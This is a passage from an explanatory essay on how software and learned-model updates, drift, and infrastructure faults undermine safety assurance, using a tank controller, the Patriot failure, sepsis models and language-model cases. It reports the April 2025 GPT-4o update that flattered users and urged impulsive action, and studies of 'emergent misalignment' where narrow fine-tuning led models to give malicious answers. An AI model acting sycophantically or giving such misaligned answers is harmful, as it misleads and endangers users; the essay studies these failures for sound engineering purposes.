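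However, a slice covers only the program. Line 10 is not in the forward slice from line 3, yet the displayed temperature will change, because the heater now comes on later. The effect passes through the liquid and re-enters the program at line 2 on a later run. The engineer has to add such links by hand, from knowledge of the plant.

Partitioning makes effects easier to trace by limiting where they can go. The operating system gives each function its own area of memory and a fixed share of the processor's time, and the hardware blocks attempts to write outside that area. If the pump and heater routines ran in separate partitions, a bad edit to the pump routine could not cause it to overwrite the heater's settings or use up the heater routine's time. The pump routine could still send the heater routine a wrong level, so engineers have to check the messages between partitions as well as the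 partitioning itself.

### Choosing which tests to rerun

The next job is to decide which regression tests to repeat, meaning tests that check that what worked before still works. Rerunning all of them is the simplest policy, but for a large system it can take days or weeks. In 1997, Rothermel and Harrold, in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, described a way to choose:

1. Run every test on the old version and record each step it takes from one statement to the next.
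2. Draw the old and new versions as graphs of statements and the possible steps between them.
3. Go through both graphs together from the start, comparing the text of the statements.
4. Wherever the text differs, select every test that took that step in the old version.

Suppose the tank has three tests: 50 litres of cold liquid, 90 litres of cold liquid and 90 litres of hot liquid. If the programmer edits only line 8, the method selects only the test with 90 litres of cold liquid, because no other test switches the heater on. If the programmer edits line 3, the method selects all three, because every run executes that line.

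But none of the three would reveal the change from 80 to 85, because both versions give the same commands at 50 litres and at 90. Only a test between 80 and 85 would distinguish the versions. A selection method picks from existing tests, so someone would still have to write this one.

The method saves more work on some programs than on others. Rothermel and Harrold tried it on seven small programs of 141 to 512 lines, in which other researchers had planted faults, and it selected 55.6 percent of the tests on average. On a 49,316-line program from an internet game, with five real modified versions, it selected only 4.8 percent of 1,035 tests. The second result comes from a single program, and the researchers had to write its tests themselves from the game's documentation, but it is fair evidence that many edits to a large program affect only a small part of what it does.

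The small programs also showed the danger of running only some of the selected tests. In one faulty version, 4,658 of 5,542 tests ran the changed code, but only three of them exposed the fault. A team that picked one of the 4,658 at random would have had less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding the fault.

### The assumption that everything else stays the same

Rothermel and Harrold proved that, under certain conditions, their method selects every existing test that can expose a fault in the new version. They had stated those conditions a year earlier, in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques* (1996). They assume that the old program gave the right output on every test and that engineers can tell which tests no longer apply. Their third condition, the Controlled Regression Testing Assumption, is that when testers repeat a test on the new version, they must hold constant everything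 that could influence the output except the code.

A test that never runs the edited lines of a program can still give a different result. This can happen when engineers move the program to a computer with less memory, when the program does not behave the same way on every run, or when its behavior depends on timing or on interactions with the outside world.

An edit to the tank's software might slow the pump routine and make the heater routine run late on every pass. The two routines exchange no data, so a slice would show no connection between them. The Therac-25's typing bug also depended on timing, so a tester repeating the same keystrokes more slowly would have missed it.

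A change can also affect other routines through shared memory. Suppose the edited pump routine stores one reading too many and overwrites the heater's target temperature, which is next in memory. The heater's code hasn't changed, but the heater now heats to the wrong temperature. Partitioning would prevent this error if the two routines were in different partitions.

The FDA acknowledges in its guidance that compilers are a further problem. A new compiler can rearrange instructions throughout a program, even in parts that nobody has edited. Comparing the old and new source code would then miss many of the differences in what the processor runs.

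Rothermel and Harrold do not conclude that the assumption is useless. They argue that testers who cannot reproduce a timing effect on demand cannot be sure they have tested it, and that it may be better to look for ways to control such conditions. An engineer preparing a safety case therefore needs evidence about more than the edit, including the compiler version, the processor, the available memory and the longest time each routine can take.

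### Why tracing fails inside a learned component

All these methods depend on showing that some cases never use the changed part. This is rarely possible for a learned component, because the same weights contribute to its answers in very different cases.

Even a model with two weights has this problem. Suppose the tank's software decides whether a high-level warning is real by calculating a score, and accepts the warning if the score is above 1:

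score = w₁ × rate of rise + w₂ × steam

The old weights are w₁ = 1.0 and w₂ = −0.5. The model has been rejecting real warnings when there is steam in the tank, so the owner retrains it on examples with steam. This raises w₁ to 1.2 and leaves w₂ unchanged.

| Warning | Rate of rise | Steam | Right answer | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 1 | Real | 0.90, wrong | 1.18, right |
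| B | 0.9 | 0 | False | 0.90, right | 1.08, wrong |

The retraining corrects warning A but breaks warning B, a case with no steam. A programmer working with written rules could have added a line that applied only when there was steam. Here every warning depends on w₁. A forward slice from w₁ would contain all the model's answers, which is accurate but does not help the engineer decide what to retest. Large networks have millions or billions of weights, and a round of training can change most of them slightly.

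In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google gave the problem its best-known name, the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input change, the weights on all the others may change too. The same applies to adding or removing an input, choosing different training data or adjusting the training settings. The paper draws on experience and contains no measurements of how large these effects are, so the slogan is best read as a warning that any answer could change, not that every answer will.

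Sculley and colleagues also point out that compilers and similar tools can find dependencies between pieces of code, but tools for finding dependencies between data sources are much less common. For example, a model may have learned to compensate for a sensor that reads too high. If someone corrects the sensor's calibration, the model will keep compensating and its answers will get worse.

Change impact analysis is still useful outside the learned component. An engineer can treat the model as a single block, assume any of its answers may change, and trace where those answers go. If the tank's model only advises the operator, and no code uses its answer to control the pump, then new weights can affect the pump only through the operator. The engineer must be sure they have found everything that uses the model's output. Sculley and colleagues warn about "undeclared consumers", other systems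 that read a model's output from a log or a shared file without its owner knowing.

### Counting what an update breaks

Engineers cannot tell from the weights which cases a change will affect, so they have to run both versions on the same cases and compare the answers. The important number is how many negative flips there are, meaning cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, like the six that surprised the tank's operator.

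Suppose a developer tests both versions of a model on 10,000 cases. The old version makes 500 errors and the new one makes 400.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 |

The new version repairs 300 of the old errors but adds 200 that were not there before. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that flip from right to wrong:

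negative flip rate = 200 / 10,000 = 2 percent

This looks small, but the rate can never be higher than the new version's error rate, which here is only 4 percent. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides one by the other to get what it calls the negative flip impact:

negative flip impact = 2 percent / 4 percent = 50 percent

Half of the new version's errors are ones that the owner could have avoided by keeping the old version.

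The totals of 500 and 400 errors would not have revealed this. There could have been no negative flips, if every error of the new version was also an error of the old one, or as many as 400, if the new version fixed all 500 old errors and made 400 new ones. If the two versions made their errors independently, the expected number would be 4 percent of the 9,500 cases that the old version got right, or 380. A report that gives only the overall accuracy of each version therefore does not show how many negative flips occurred.

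Ordinary training does not specifically prevent flips. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that training reduces the overall chance of error without constraining what the model does in any one case. The paper also describes flips in robustness, where the old version withstood deliberate tampering with an input and the new one does not. A test on untampered inputs would miss these.

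The count also weights all errors equally. If the 300 repaired cases were false alarms and the 200 new errors were missed overflows, the new version would be more accurate but also more dangerous. A safety engineer therefore has to examine each flipped case and what it could lead to.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A negative flip may occur in a case similar to those the developer set out to improve, but research on large language models has also found changes much further from the target. Some of this research involves fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called the effect "emergent misalignment". A misaligned answer is one that goes against what people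 want from the model, such as malicious advice.

Later work has reproduced the effect with other material. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave by fine-tuning each on one narrow subject. The researchers asked each model 168 questions from outside its subject, asking each question eight times.

| Subject of the fine-tuning | Misaligned answers out of 1,344 | Share |
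|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 360 | 26.8 percent |
| Finance | 464 | 34.5 percent |
| Sports | 367 | 27.3 percent |

The researchers also measured how fine-tuning changed each model's preference between a good and a bad answer to the same question. For all three models, the preference moved towards the bad answer in nine of the ten pairs set aside for checking. Ten pairs is a small sample, and the answers all came from the medical model, but the comparison with the original model helps to show that the fine-tuning caused the shift.

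In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined activations, the signals inside the network. Fine-tuning shifted them in similar directions for the training questions and for unrelated test questions, as one would expect if both kinds of question rely on the same weights. The researchers also tried different training schedules, but found none that taught the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere. They describe the damage as uneven, though, with some questions much more affected than others.

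There is good reason not to apply these percentages to ordinary updates, because most of the experiments used training data that researchers had chosen for being bad, which a careful developer would try to keep out. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, tested harmless data instead. The researchers fine-tuned models on aesthetic preferences and on toilet humour, then used another language model to judge the answers to eight general questions. Among the coherent answers, 5.88 percent were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.52 percent after training on toilet humour.

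These rates are close to the 4.01 percent that another group had found after training on deliberately bad code. The paper favours the interpretation that even innocent changes can have side effects. A rate of 4 or 5 percent is therefore poor evidence that bad training data in particular caused the harm. A fair comparison needs the same model's rates before any fine-tuning and after harmless fine-tuning.

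*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that narrowly fine-tuned models often contradicted themselves when asked the same thing several times, while leading commercial models rarely did. It concludes that many of these experimental models are broken, and that findings about them may not carry over to realistic ones. This is a serious objection to claims that such a model has acquired a bad character, but a weaker one to the use of the experiments here. If training on one narrow subject leaves a model incoherent on others, its effects have still spread well beyond that subject.

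### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, the language model that ran OpenAI's ChatGPT at the time. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

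Nobody had set out to make the model more flattering. OpenAI's developers often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model. This update included changes to how the model used feedback from users, its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. In training, OpenAI uses several signals to reward a model for good answers, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

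Before the release, OpenAI put the combined model through several kinds of check:

- Its automated tests of ability and behaviour generally gave good results, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. As flattery tends to please, this was weak evidence that nothing was wrong.
- Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
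- Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI released the update because the measured results were good and the testers' doubts were subjective. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measured results are good. It had lacked these tests even though its own specification for its models has a whole section on avoiding sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

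OpenAI's own account includes no measurements, so outsiders cannot check how much each change contributed. Fortune also reports that a hacker claimed to have found differences between the model's hidden instructions before and after the withdrawal, and thought they could explain the flattery. But OpenAI says it edited those instructions on the Sunday night to reduce the problem quickly, so one would expect differences whether or not the original instructions had caused the flattery.

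Whatever the exact cause, the case counts against the common argument that an update is safe if each of its changes is safe. OpenAI had evidence for each change separately and expected the combined update to be fairly subtle. Two edits in separate partitions of ordinary code may well have separate effects, but when two changes go into training one set of weights, engineers need evidence about the combination.

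### Reports about a surgical navigation system

Safety engineers most want to know whether adding or changing a learned component has hurt people who use the machine. This may have happened with the TruDi Navigation System, a prominent recent case, though the evidence is weak. The device shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 its supplier, Acclarent, announced that the software would use machine learning.

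A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared the reports that the FDA received before and after a learned component was added to a device. In the device's first three years or so on the market, without the component, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Two patients who had strokes are suing, and allege that the learned component contributed to their injuries.

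The reports rose from about 3 a year to about 25. But nobody can calculate failure rates from them without the number of operations in each period. Surgeons may have used the device more often or become more willing to report problems. The FDA warns that the reports it receives often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that they cannot establish a cause by themselves. Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports about devices on the FDA's list of AI devices, and only 115 mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming.

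Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It also says no credible evidence links the device or its AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

It is also unclear how the change could have caused these injuries. According to Acclarent, the learned component identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports instead allege that the device misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. If the code that tracks the instruments is separate, the learned component may have had nothing to do with that problem. If the two share data, memory or processor time, or if the new display led surgeons to misread the old one, the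 effects could have spread. The number of reports is a reason to investigate these possible links, but it does not show whether they exist. An investigator with access to the software could trace them and replay recorded operations on both versions.

### How far developers can limit the effects

Cases like these show that an update's effects can spread, but they give little idea of how often this happens, because updates that cause no trouble are rarely investigated. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account mentions only one withdrawal. This is mild evidence that most updates do no obvious harm, although tests that could miss sycophancy might also have missed smaller changes. Even in the experiments with deliberately bad training data, about two-thirds or more of answers to unrelated questions were not misaligned.

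In the worked example, too, the old and new versions were both right in 9,300 of the 10,000 cases. But nobody could have listed the 200 negative flips before running the test, which is a problem for a safety case. Zhang and colleagues found some signs that a model's activations before fine-tuning can help predict which questions will go wrong afterwards. If this holds up, engineers could test those questions first. The prediction would still be statistical, whereas a slice through written code can rule out an effect if the conditions hold.

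Developers can also make flips less common. One approach changes what the training process tries to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty for breaking cases the old version got right

A larger penalty weight λ pushes training harder toward keeping the old version's correct answers, but lowers accuracy somewhat. *Positive-Congruent Training* and *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training* both present ways to update a model with fewer flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The second paper also covers inputs that have been tampered with. The penalty applies only to cases in the training data, so unless someone can prove mathematically that the two networks agree, the new version may still fail on an untested case that the old one handled correctly.

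A more reliable way to confine a change is to divide the learned component. The tank's owner could use one model for warnings when the heater is on and another when it is off, with a line of ordinary code to choose between them. Retraining the heater-on model would then leave the other model's weights unchanged, and engineers could check that line of code by ordinary tracing. Sculley and colleagues say that isolating models in this way is useful where a problem divides naturally. But they warn that when a system combines several models' answers to a single question, improving one model can make the combined answer worse if its remaining errors coincide more often with those of the others.

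The owner could also keep the old version running beside the new one and ask the operator to check whenever the two versions disagree. If the model in the worked example gives only two possible answers, the versions disagree in 500 of the 10,000 cases: the 300 repairs and the 200 negative flips. An operator who always checked correctly would therefore catch every flip, but would have to check one in every 20 warnings. The 200 cases that both versions get wrong would still go unnoticed, because both would give the same wrong answer.

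## Behaviour that changes when no code does

Most of the cases so far began when someone changed the software. The tank owner's fourth premise is that, between such changes, the software goes on behaving as it did when someone approved it.

Saying that software "behaves as it did" can mean that it gives the same output for the same input, or that it does its job as well as before. Freezing a learned component's weights normally keeps its output for a given input the same. But how well the component does its job also depends on which inputs it receives, and those can change while the weights and code stay the same.

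### The same function with different inputs

A frozen model is a fixed function h, which turns an input x into an output h(x). Its error rate in use is an average over the kinds of input it meets:

error rate = share of kind 1 × error rate on kind 1 + share of kind 2 × error rate on kind 2 + …

If the right answers stay the same, freezing a model's weights fixes its error rate on each kind of input, but has no effect on how often each kind occurs.

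The tank's old warning model was wrong about every warning that came with the heater on and right about all the others. When 20 of every 100 warnings came with the heater on, its error rate was 20 percent. If the heater runs longer in a cold winter and 50 of every 100 warnings come with it on, the error rate rises to 50 percent, although the model would still give the same output for any given warning as it did in summer.

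Engineers call such changes drift. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) names covariate, prior and concept shifts as three kinds that affect health data.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, as in the cold winter.

Prior shift is a change in how often each answer is the right one. Suppose a model accepts 90 percent of real warnings and 10 percent of false ones. If 50 of every 100 warnings are real, it accepts 45 real ones and 5 false ones. If only 10 are real, it accepts 9 real ones and 9 false ones, so half of the warnings it accepts waste the operator's time.

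Concept shift is a change in the right answer to a given input. If the owner switches to a liquid that foams, a sensor reading that used to mean a full tank may now mean foam on a half-full one.

Drift often just makes a known accident more frequent, but it can also lead to one that nobody has analysed. A change in the surroundings can make new states reachable while the software version stays the same, as with the tank in a colder building.

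### A sepsis model in the first months of Covid

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this first version had static coefficients, so it was a frozen model.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted a sepsis model's alerts around each health system's first case of Covid-19, using the same alert threshold throughout.

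| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9 percent | 21 percent |

Part of the rise occurred because the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left patients who were sicker on average. But if the hospitals had lost only patients who were not setting off alerts, the share would have risen to about 14 percent (953 / 6,634). The number of alerts also rose by 43 percent, which cancelled operations alone cannot explain.

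Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have correctly flagged patients who were in danger. More than a quarter of hospital patients in the first Covid wave needed intensive care or died. But many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment. The alerts also took up nurses' time when they had little to spare.

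Several independent evaluations had found that the first version performed poorly, so it would be wrong to conclude that the pandemic spoiled a good model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison of one function on different inputs in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They ran the first version silently at four health systems while testing its successor. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 at one site to 0.84 at another.

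Freezing a model keeps its faults as well as its strengths, and more than 100 organisations were still using that version in August 2025 although the successor did better at all four sites.

### Slower drift in hospitals

The pandemic was an extreme case, but drift also happens in ordinary years. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives the example of a sepsis model trained on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than expected from its original performance.

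In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which their weights, thresholds and intended uses stayed the same. He measured AUROC and calibration, which is how well predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 percent of the patients it gives a 30 percent risk have the outcome. The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a lower slope means that the model overstates high risks and understates low ones.

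| What the system predicts | AUROC before use | AUROC after six months | Slope before use | Slope after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis, in outpatients | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| A bad outcome, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, the deterioration and sepsis systems each lost only 0.01 in AUROC, but their calibration slopes fell to 0.88 and 0.86. They still ranked patients almost as well as before, but the risks they gave were already wrong. When staff act on a fixed threshold, poor calibration changes how many patients cross it.

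The patients had not changed much. For the deterioration system, worsening calibration was more closely linked to missing inputs (−0.42) than to demographics (−0.05), on a scale where a larger negative number means a closer link. The inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished staff notes.

The evidence is limited because Kopanitsa is the only author, all four systems are anonymous and belong to one organisation, and his figures show associations, not causes. Some of the fall may also have occurred because the validation data were more complete than the data available in live use. Unlike drift, that difference would not explain why the results kept getting worse after the first six months.

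### Changes to sensors and data upstream

Many of those missing inputs came from laboratories and staff that a model's maker does not control. A scanner or sensor manufacturer can also change a model's inputs without knowing that the model exists.

*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* simulates a scanner manufacturer's update to its image processing that makes the pictures sharper. The update abruptly shifts the balance between an AI model's missed cases and false alarms, even though a person might welcome the sharper pictures.

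*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* suggests how large such effects could be. It compares one algorithm's performance on breast X-rays from three types of machine. Setting a separate threshold for each type cut the number of X-rays that the algorithm flagged by nearly a third. The paper does not measure change over time, but a clinic that replaced one machine with another and kept its old threshold could see a similar difference immediately.

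The tank's two-weight model shows how this happens. With its original weights, a rate of rise of 1.2 and no steam give a score of 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1, so the model accepts the warning. Suppose the level sensor's maker then updates the firmware to smooth out noise, and the same rise registers as 0.9. The score falls to 0.9, which is below the threshold, so the model rejects a real warning.

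Here someone did change some software, and may have reviewed the change carefully. But they reviewed the sensor, which now gives steadier readings, and had no reason to review the model.

### Memory and continued learning

Some software carries information from one use to the next, so its output depends on what it has stored as well as on the current input:

output = h(x, m)

Here m is the stored information, which includes the weights if the model keeps learning. Freezing the weights removes the FDA's concern about such models.

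Freezing the weights does not remove memory kept outside them. Suppose the tank's model has frozen weights, but its threshold starts at 1.00 and rises by 0.01 whenever the operator dismisses a warning. After 30 dismissals the threshold is 1.30, and the model rejects a warning with a score of 1.2 that it would have accepted on its first day. A language model that reads notes from earlier conversations before answering can also change its behaviour, because the notes can grow for months while the weights stay fixed.

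An engineer could reasonably treat the memory m as another input, in which case the function has not changed. The tests then have to cover the values m may reach after long use, and a tester who starts each test with an empty memory will never see them.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

Ordinary programs have stored values too. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot missile-defence battery protecting the air base there had failed to track the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

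The computer counted tenths of a second from startup. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert this count into seconds. A tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form, and the computer could keep only 24 bits. The conversion was therefore slightly wrong, and the error grew with the count.

The prediction told the radar which part of the sky to examine, an area called the range gate. GAO's figures imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres a second, so even a small error in time moved the gate a long way:

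0.3433 seconds × 2,000 metres per second ≈ 687 metres

| Hours running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the target fell outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The Patriot's designers built it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and expected it to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, the Army put batteries in permanent positions and left them on. A battery that crews restart every few hours never reaches the state in which its radar looks in the wrong place, so the change in use made that failure possible.

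The Army had some warning. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The system would lose a target at 50 percent, and because the shift grew in proportion to time, the limit was easy to calculate:

8 hours × 50 / 20 = 20 hours

Army officials did not do this calculation because they assumed nobody ran a battery for that long. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but did not say how many hours that meant. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

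Restarting the system takes 60 to 90 seconds and sets the clock back to zero. Restarts every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 55 metres. If the battery had tracked the Scud, it would have had a chance to fire, though not a guaranteed hit.

The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, but the error did not depend on any of those changes. It would have kept growing in any version that converted time in the same way.

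### Rounding and server load

Rounding can also affect learned components, though with different consequences. A large language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, based on the probability of each option. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same text every time.

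A language model often gives different answers to the same request, even when its code has not changed. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines sent an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers among the 1,000 responses. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

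The cause is the order in which the computer adds numbers. Suppose it rounds each result to three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A server handles requests in batches, which grow when more people use the service. The size of a batch can affect how the server's chips divide up the additions in the model's calculations, and therefore how the results are rounded. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in rounding can reverse their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

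Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

Both versions of the birthplace are right, because Queens is part of New York City, and nothing in the experiment suggests that answers get worse under load. But the variation makes testing harder, because a single pass shows that the model can pass the test, not that it will pass whenever the server is busy. If a safety function depends on whether a score is just above or just below a threshold, engineers need either to make the calculations repeatable or to run the test many times.

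### Faults in the system that runs a model

Between August and early September 2025, three faults made answers worse for some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the worse answers solely to the infrastructure that runs the models.

One fault sent some requests for a model called Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8 percent of requests. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread its traffic made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, a programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

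Another fault occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word. A wrong setting on one type of chip caused this fault.

The remaining fault sometimes excluded the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for a similar problem in December 2024. In August they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, which the workaround had hidden much as the Therac-20's protective circuits had hidden a dangerous bug from its users.

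These faults came from changes to code and settings that Anthropic made on its own servers. A customer who sent the same request to the same model name had changed nothing and could not have seen any difference in advance.

Anthropic's own tests also missed the problem. Anthropic says the tests were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. As a rough illustration, suppose a model usually gets 800 of 1,000 test questions right, and its score varies by about a dozen between runs. A fault that spoils 0.8 percent of the answers would affect eight questions, about six of which the model would otherwise have got right. The score would therefore fall by about six, which is within the usual variation.

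### When a supplier replaces a hosted model

A supplier can also replace the model itself, and Lee and colleagues pointed out that this may happen without notice. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so someone who used it in ChatGPT throughout that time would have encountered six versions under one name.

Such an update is an ordinary software change for the supplier, who can compare the versions before release. The owner of an application that relies on the model may not know it has changed. In the earlier example, the new version got 200 of 10,000 cases wrong that the old one had got right. If a supplier made that replacement without notice, an application sending 500 requests a day would receive about ten such errors daily, even though the supplier's overall accuracy figures would show an improvement.

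Some suppliers let customers choose a fixed version, which prevents silent replacement while that version remains available. When the supplier retires it, the owner at least knows that a change is coming. Fixing the version does not prevent faults in the servers, as users of Sonnet 4 found.

### When people use the system differently

The crews at Dhahran changed how a system was used by leaving it on. Users can change how they use a system without breaking any written rule. For example, the tank's operator might start to fill it in the evening and leave it overnight, although the analysts had assumed someone would be in the room.

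People also change a model's inputs when they change how they work. If nurses on a busy ward start entering notes at the end of a shift instead of after each visit, a model that reads those notes has less information for most of the day. This may be part of what Kopanitsa observed, since unfinished notes were among the missing inputs. He also examined how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts from two of the systems, but found no clear link with worsening calibration.

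A useful model can appear inaccurate because staff act on its warnings. Suppose the deterioration system flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would need to move to intensive care if nobody acted. The ward team treats them early, and only 30 have to move. The model then appears to overstate the risk, although its warnings kept ten patients out of intensive care. Kopanitsa acknowledges that using a system can influence the outcomes used to judge it, so some of the decline in his figures could reflect success. If a hospital responded by retraining the model on these outcomes, the model might stop flagging patients who still need help.

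### What freezing the weights prevents

Freezing is a real safeguard against continued learning, and also against the side effects of retraining. It does much less about the other mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Does freezing the weights prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Drift in the population or environment | No |
| Changed sensors or upstream data | No |
| Continued learning | Yes |
| Memory kept outside the weights | No |
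| Rounding that varies with server load | No |
| Faults in the system that runs the model | No |
| A supplier replacing a hosted model | Only if the supplier keeps the version fixed |
| People using the system differently | No |

The owner of the tank can avoid some of these changes by running the model on a computer at the plant, with fixed software and no stored history. The weather, the liquid, the sensors and the operators would still change. The owner could not adapt a frozen model to those changes, so it may become less safe than one that someone retrains with care.

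### A review that nobody starts

Both the nuclear and the FDA tests wait for someone to propose a change, so most of these mechanisms would never set them off.

In some of these cases, such as the surge of Covid patients into hospitals, there was no decision to review. In others, someone made a decision about something other than the software. The Army decided where to station its batteries, and a scanner manufacturer might decide to sharpen its images. The people responsible may not know that a piece of software depends on what they are changing. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, lists a switch to different laboratory hardware among the things that can make a model's predictions fail. A hospital would probably treat that switch as an equipment purchase rather than a software change.

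*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, lists changes that can undermine a safety claim during operation, including changes in hardware, software, calibration, communication, human behaviour and task scope. A process that depends on software change requests would miss most of them.

Instead, a complaint or an unexpected measurement usually prompted action. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid patient arrived, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses had reported too many of them. Anthropic's users began to report worse answers in early August 2025, but the company could not at first tell these reports from ordinary complaints, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. The Army learned of the Patriot's timing error because Israeli commanders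 had attached data recorders to their batteries. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down.

Complaints work best when mistakes are frequent and easy to see. Nurses notice when alerts double, but they are less likely to notice that a model has started to understate some patients' risk, because a missing alert gives them nothing to report. Outcomes that would reveal the problem can also be slow to arrive. For the diagnostic system Kopanitsa studied, a confirmed diagnosis typically took two to eight weeks.

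Regulators use surveillance as well as change requests. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* describes the traditional approach to medical devices as initial validation followed by periodic surveillance. Surveillance can catch slow drift, but the approach assumes that a system will stay fairly stable if its surroundings do, so someone still has to notice when the surroundings have changed. At Dhahran, that would have meant comparing how long the battery had been running with the few hours its designers had planned for.

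## When rules require a learned system to be reassessed

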